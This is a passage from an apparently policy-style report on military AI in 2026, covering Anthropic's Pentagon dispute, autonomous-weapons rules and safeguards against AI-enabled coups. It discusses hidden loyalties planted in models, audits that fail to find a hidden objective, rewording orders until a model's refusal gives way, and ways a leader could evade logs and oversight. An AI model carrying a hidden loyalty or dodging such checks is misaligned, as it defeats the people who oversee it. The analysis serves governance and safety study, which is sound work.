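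The sources were anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, though a proof is weak evidence of political or military skill. The sources also said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. A company that cannot control its best model may be unable to use it, even with exclusive access, which fits the displacement claim better than the concentration claim.

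### What a few months' lead is worth

In markets, a trading firm can profit from a better forecast within seconds, so a three-month lead is a long one. But its rivals can buy any public model on the day of its release, so the firm needs a private system or early access to someone else's. If it got early access to every new model, its advantage would last as long as the arrangement did, though its own orders would still limit its earnings by moving prices against it. Interconnects describes a similar pattern in the wider market, where closed models make more valuable tasks possible and open models reduce the cost of tasks that AI can already do.

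An election is decided on one day. If a party had exclusive access to a new model for three months at a random point in a two-year cycle, the chance that those months included election day would be one in eight. A developer that wanted to help one side could raise that chance by timing the release. Even then, the party would gain only if the new model helped it win noticeably more votes than the older one would, and the 2026 midterms gave little sign that AI was deciding races.

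Armies adopt new systems slowly. In 2026 the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove one supplier's models, almost twice the 93-day gap that Raschka measured. If installing a model takes as long as removing one, an equally good open model could appear before the army finished. A cyberattack needs much less preparation and could be over before a rival caught up. Open models do catch up, though. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

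### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The supplier that the Pentagon removed was Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following sequence from a later court opinion:

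1. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".
2. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.
3. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk.
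5. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The war with Iran began two days after the refusal, with Claude still part of Maven.

Hegseth's department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to drop its limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The measures do conflict, because one removes Claude and the other keeps it, but the same worry could be behind both, since a supplier's refusal does the most damage when the army depends on that supplier.

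Anthropic challenged both versions of the designation, which were issued under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, issued under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk.

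On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a short record. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Who should set the limits

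The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, so a company that adds its own limits is making defence policy without a mandate. Commanders also cannot plan around a system that might refuse an order during a battle. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, gives the practical argument that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The appeals court's majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

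Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell something and the government should not punish it for doing so. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

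The law may also restrict the most dangerous uses the least. If the US Constitution does not prohibit the loyal robot army that Davidson fears, terms allowing "any lawful use" would not prohibit it either, and the supplier may be one of the few parties left who could refuse.

I think both arguments are incomplete. The government has a strong case for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for applying a label that also affects what other contractors use. Anthropic is well justified in stating its terms before anyone signs, but no army should let a supplier keep the power to change a model during an operation.

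A supplier's refusal is also a weak check while others are willing to sell. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) describes Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million for frontier AI companies and a plan to put Elon Musk's Grok on military networks. If five companies could do the work and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of all five refusing would be 1 in 32.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

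The government can also take models away from everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as de facto licensing, though it notes that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary system of early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

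A Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, arrived during those 19 days. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but Washington could not recall it once people had downloaded it. The order therefore limited what Anthropic's customers could use but not what was available to users of open models, who include America's rivals.

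### Suppliers and the decision to go to war

Most governments have much less power over these companies than Washington does. Hammond-Errey (2026) argues in *Architectures of AI* that AI depends on data, energy, computing power, connections and skilled workers, and that a few mostly American companies control much of this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold an estimated 70% of the world's cloud computing market. Such companies could coerce a smaller state by threatening to cut off a service, reward it by offering one, or influence its voters through social media.

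After Russia invaded Ukraine, at least 18 American technology companies offered Ukraine help, often for free. SpaceX's Starlink satellites connected its army, though service was disrupted at key moments. Because the war had already started, Starlink is evidence that a company can affect how a country fights, but only indirect evidence that it can affect whether a country goes to war. Hammond-Errey acknowledges that researchers have rarely studied how governments make that decision. A government might still give in to an ultimatum sooner if it expected to lose its communications on the first day of a war.

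Another of Hammond-Errey's examples suggests that a government can influence whether a company withdraws its services. In May 2025, Microsoft reportedly blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions on him. A country that relies on an American supplier may have to consider the US government's decisions as much as the supplier's.

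### Developers, integrators and governments

A developer such as Anthropic builds the model and can withhold it, while an integrator such as Palantir connects the model to the customer's data and other software and can withhold that connection.

| | What it can withhold | What weakens its position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | New models and access to existing ones | Customers can switch, and Washington can restrict its sales |
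| Integrator | The system that joins data, models and users | It depends on government contracts and rules |
| US government | Contracts and, in practice, permission to release | It relies on companies to build the models |
| Smaller government | Contracts and access to its own market | It may have no equally good supplier at home |

How much a sudden withdrawal hurts depends mainly on how long the customer needs to replace the system. Suppose a system is worth $v$ a day to an army, its best substitute is worth $v'$, and switching takes $T$ days, during which the army has neither. Over the first year, the army loses

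$$Tv+(365-T)(v-v')$$

With $v=100$, $v'=90$ and a switch that takes 10 days, the loss is 4,550. If the switch takes 180 days, the loss is 19,850, and even a perfect substitute would reduce it only to 18,000. Advance notice avoids most of the loss because the army can install the substitute while the old system still runs, as the Pentagon gave itself time to do with Claude.

This favours integrators over developers. The Pentagon began replacing Claude but kept Maven, which had previously worked without a language model. Replacing Palantir would probably take longer, because officers would lose the whole system, not just one part. But Palantir has not refused the Pentagon anything comparable, so nobody has tested how much power this gives it.

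Anthropic refused and lost the contract. A $200 million contract would be at most 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so the designation's effect on other customers may matter more. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts. But a Law360 article by lawyers, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

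On this evidence, the US government had more power in 2026 than either developers or integrators, although the courts may still reduce that power. A president is therefore more likely than a chief executive to benefit from concentrated AI power, as Davidson also thought. Developers have more power than smaller states, and more control than the US government over models they never release. The government can cancel a contract or block a sale, but neither step stops a company's staff from using an unreleased model.

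## Safeguards for military command and against control by a few

American military policy allows a weapon to choose and attack a target without a person approving that strike. People must exercise judgement over the use of force, but they may do so before launch. Rules requiring human judgement address the claim that AI displaces human decision-makers. They do much less about the claim that it concentrates power, because a president who had to approve every shot by a robot army could still use it to carry out a coup.

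### What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the requirements below come from the 2023 text.

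Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets with no further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. To field an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon normally has to:

1. design it so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
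2. get approval from three senior officials before formal development begins
3. test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and make sure that it stops or asks an operator for input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area
4. give operators controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off
5. get three senior approvals again before fielding it

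A weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if its algorithms, mission or expected targets change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals, and neither do some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

### Judgement and approval

Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). Requiring an officer to approve each interception would make some defences useless. If 20 missiles approached a ship within a minute, the officer would have three seconds for each one.

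With the Israeli Harpy drone, the commander's judgement comes before launch. The drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Suppose a commander sends one over a stretch of coast for two hours. The commander has judged that any radar there belongs to the enemy and is worth destroying, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. That judgement may be enough over an empty coast but far too little near a civilian airport, which has its own radars.

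The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the standard of "appropriate" human judgement vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what "appropriate" means. Both points are fair, but the vagueness allows an official who wants less human involvement to call the lower level appropriate, and it would be hard to prove that this broke the rule.

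The standard can also require more than human approval. People reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each name Lavender produced, which kept a human in the loop but involved hardly any judgement.

Even during an attack, the two kinds of weapon can be hard to tell apart. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or are now choosing targets themselves.

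Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend more on the instructions for using it than on its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but operators have made the final decision to strike. An army could remove that step by changing its procedures. The drone would then no longer count as semi-autonomous, and the directive would require the senior approvals that the army could previously skip.

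Maven probably falls outside the directive, because it recommends targets and is not itself a weapon. A drone that chooses one truck could therefore need two rounds of senior approval, while software that ranks 1,000 targets a day for officers to approve needs neither. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects these steps as a weapon system. That would bring senior approval closer to the stage where several checks failed at Minab.

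### Who could enforce the directive

The directive binds American forces, but it is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies the rules or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders would therefore struggle to detect a breach unless an insider reported it or a weapon failed in public.

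Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement, though the letter alone cannot stop such a revision.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would write the human judgement standard and the review process into law, which would make them harder to change. It would also require a way for operators to intervene and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.

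Those records would help most with detection, because investigators could compare the software's recommendations with what the officer saw. But the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would check the weapons, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so the Senate committee's rules had not become law through it.

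### What the United States, China and the UN have agreed

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is fairly clear because it covers a single decision, but it does not rule out using AI to interpret warnings and advise on targets. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI system would still meet the statement's standard of human control.

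Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He also described the understanding as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

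Neither description settles whether someone has to approve a strike. Under the first, which sounds stricter, a person could be "involved" by setting the objective and watching the results. The campaign against Iran would satisfy the second even if software had chosen and attacked all 13,000 targets alone, because Trump decided to go to war.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade. The UN had hoped for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but in July Just Security described the talks as still short of their main goals. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums do not share a definition of these weapons.

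| | Whether it binds | What it covers | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No, it is a political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No agreed inspections |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | No treaty or published text, only Bessent's account | "Major" military actions, or possibly all military decisions | Bessent described no method |
| UN talks | No treaty as of July 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons, if countries can define them | A treaty would have to create a method |

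Detection is the hardest part for all three, because inspectors have no physical test for AI like the ones they use on missiles. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but not whether a person ordered it. Researchers are learning to interpret the internal workings of AI systems, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

An unverified promise would not change the scores in the delegation game, though it could reassure leaders who already fear mistakes by machines. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Two armies could, for instance, tell each other about accidents with autonomous weapons. Both could then learn how often the machines fail, though this would not prove that either was keeping its promise.

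### Rules and logs for the people in control

Rules that keep people in charge do not stop one of those people from abusing AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose rules on what AI may do for its controllers. AI would obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and government systems would not serve the ruling party's interests. A developer can write these rules into a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. A contract can also restrict what a government does with the model.

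Partisan use can be hard to recognise from a single request. An official might ask an AI system to check a company's tax returns for irregularities, which is ordinary work. If the official makes 300 such requests and 290 concern donors to the opposition, the pattern is obvious, but only to someone who can see them all. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to log how people use their systems and review the logs over time, taking each user's job into account.

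The reviewers also need to be independent of the person they are checking. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information about sensitive uses with officials, outside auditors and legislators from every major party, and having courts and legislative committees oversee any central AI project. A president could evade this oversight by classifying the logs or running a copy of the model without logging. Reviewing logs afterwards works best when a plotter needs many harmful answers, but in an army one obeyed order could be enough, and a coup can be over before anyone reads the logs.

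A government cannot change a contract's terms without the supplier's agreement, which made contracts look especially promising as a safeguard in 2025. But it can replace a supplier that refuses new terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The June 2026 memorandum extends this approach by ordering agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Agency heads can grant exceptions to the order for up to a year.

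The White House memorandum also forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The president is at the top of that chain, so these limits offer little protection against a president who wants to break them.

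### How an audit could find a hidden loyalty

A model with a hidden loyalty might follow every rule during testing. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

Auditors therefore need much more than conversations with the system. Davidson and colleagues would give them access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced that data and the history of changes to the code. Dividing the work among separate teams would make it harder for one person to plant a loyalty at every stage. A second person would review each piece of code, although the author and reviewer could conspire.

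After the audit, developers could take a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from all its weights. Changing any weight would almost certainly change the code. If several institutions kept copies of the fingerprint, an army could check that the model it installed was the one the auditors had examined. But this check would not reveal a loyalty the auditors had missed.

The head of the company is best placed to defeat an audit, because they can restrict what auditors see. The danger grows if one developer is far ahead of everyone else. Outside auditors might not understand its methods, and the company's own auditing systems might share the loyalty they are supposed to detect.

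### Several suppliers and several commanders

Buying AI from several suppliers limits the damage that one disloyal system can do, but only if the others resist it. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its systems. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole force is disloyal. With ten suppliers that each control a tenth of the force, the chance that at least one is disloyal is

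$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

Having ten suppliers would make a successful coup more likely if one disloyal tenth of the force were enough, as Davidson thinks it could be when the rest does nothing. If the other systems would fight back and a plotter needed more than half the force, at least six suppliers would have to be disloyal. There is about a 1 in 6,800 chance of that, and all six would also have to serve the same person. A policy of buying from several suppliers therefore also needs a rule for what the loyal systems should do when others attack the government.

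The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If all ten used the same frontier model to design their systems, a loyalty in that model could spread to the whole force, and the risk would be back at 10%. The June memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, but the stated reason is to avoid dependence on a single company. It does not require the systems to check one another.

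Davidson and colleagues also propose dividing command, so that no individual could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to block them. If five officials each had a 30% chance of refusing an illegal order, all five would approve it only about 17% of the time. Appointing the officials independently matters as much as the number of approvals required, because a president who replaced them with loyalists, each with a 5% chance of refusing, would get all five approvals 77% of the time.

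Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on Pentagon plans to bring autonomous forces closer together through a new command, which Hegseth proposed two months earlier. Whether this concentrates control depends on who gives the orders in battle. The Senate committee's version of such a command would train and prepare the forces, but other commands would use them. This would divide authority more than having one headquarters do both.

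### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers, developers could try to preserve a soldier's ability to refuse orders. The system would check orders against the law, refuse clearly illegal ones and perhaps alert people outside the chain of command. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic already instructs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. The constitution covers the company's general-purpose models, so a model built for the military could follow different rules.

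Replacing many soldiers with copies of one AI model removes many separate chances for someone to refuse an order. If 100 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. But 100 copies of one model, given the same order in the same words, may all respond alike, so the chance of any refusal could be close to 5%.

A leader could also ask repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order 99% of the time, and each rewording gives an independent result. After 100 attempts, the chance that it has agreed at least once is

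$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

The nuclear experiments showed that a change of language can alter a model's answer, so a leader whose order is refused may be able to get it accepted by rewording it. Logging every attempt and locking the system after a refusal would help. But a leader with access to a version that was not trained to refuse would not need to persuade it, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to restrict access to such versions or avoid making them.

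The law is difficult to apply in a constitutional crisis. Davidson and colleagues note that some steps towards a coup may also be legal, so a rule against breaking the law would not prevent them.

### Which measures existed by December 2026

| Measure | Law, policy or practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI behaviour | Model specs at some developers, and the memorandum's ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance | Contract terms and laws that stop AI from helping with a coup |
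| Audits for hidden loyalties | Research trials | Independent audits with full access to training data and code |
| Access for several institutions | Early access that developers choose to give | Guaranteed access for legislators, auditors and opposition parties |
| Several suppliers | A presidential order to bring in models from multiple vendors | A ban on developing military AI with a single provider |
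| Logs | Monitoring by developers | Target-selection records required by law, and usage logs open to courts and all major parties |
| Divided command | The ordinary chain of command | Several approvals or a judge's veto for robot forces |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Refusal training in general-purpose models | The same training in military systems |

Most entries in the middle column depend on a company or the president continuing to support them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argue that they would still help. Some leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity came up, and safeguards reduce those opportunities. Removing a safeguard can also alert opponents. This second argument is a good one, but it applies only to measures already in use, such as an existing audit whose abolition people would notice.

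Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to safeguards early. A party leader who does not know who will win the next election may want to prevent any winner from using AI to stay in office permanently. That reason weakens once someone is clearly ahead.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Giving more institutions access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to monopolise it, but easier for criminals or foreign governments to steal it. Suppose each institution with a copy of a dangerous model has a 1% chance of having it stolen each year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 5% with five institutions and about 39% with 50.

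Davidson and colleagues would reduce this conflict by setting different access rules for different AI abilities. They would share strategic advice widely, including with all political parties, because most of its uses are harmless and an opposition could use it to spot a leader's plan. AI that can break into computers would go first to people who protect important systems, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's early release. AI that designs weapons would stay restricted, and several government bodies would monitor its use. Institutions could also use a model through a monitored service without holding a copy, which makes theft less likely but lets the developer cut them off.

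Oversight can concentrate power too. A single national AI project could reduce the pressure to race and better protect models from foreign spies. But it would also leave the government with one supplier and remove the rival developers best able to check that supplier's work. Davidson and colleagues advise against such a project unless other dangers make it necessary. If a country builds one anyway, they suggest having the legislature approve its leaders and letting several companies sell access to its models.

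Logs of requests made to an AI system create a similar difficulty, because they could help a court expose a coup but could also help a president find the people likely to resist one. An agency that could read every request would know what opposition politicians were planning and which officials had asked whether an order was legal. Splitting access, so that a court has to approve each search, would make both uses harder, but it would slow a legitimate investigation less than it would slow a search for everyone who had expressed doubts.

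A machine that refuses an order takes a decision away from the person who gave it, which is the kind of displacement at issue in this report. The problem is mild while human soldiers remain, because the commander can ask them instead, and they decide whether to obey. It becomes serious once none do, because the machine's refusal is then final. A model that wrongly refused lawful orders might also disable a whole army at once. The White House wants military AI to be steerable and controllable, which would help prevent this but would also help a president who was giving illegal orders.

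Human approval has a different weakness, because AI can act as a "moral buffer" that separates people from responsibility for killing (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*). An officer can blame the recommendation, the supplier can blame the data and the commander can blame the officer. A person's veto protects the public only if that person could have known the recommendation was wrong, had time to refuse it and will have to answer for the result.

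Investigators must then be independent of those they investigate, and voters must be able to read their findings. The inquiry into the Minab strike met neither condition, because the Pentagon investigated its own forces and Americans voted in the midterms without seeing the findings.
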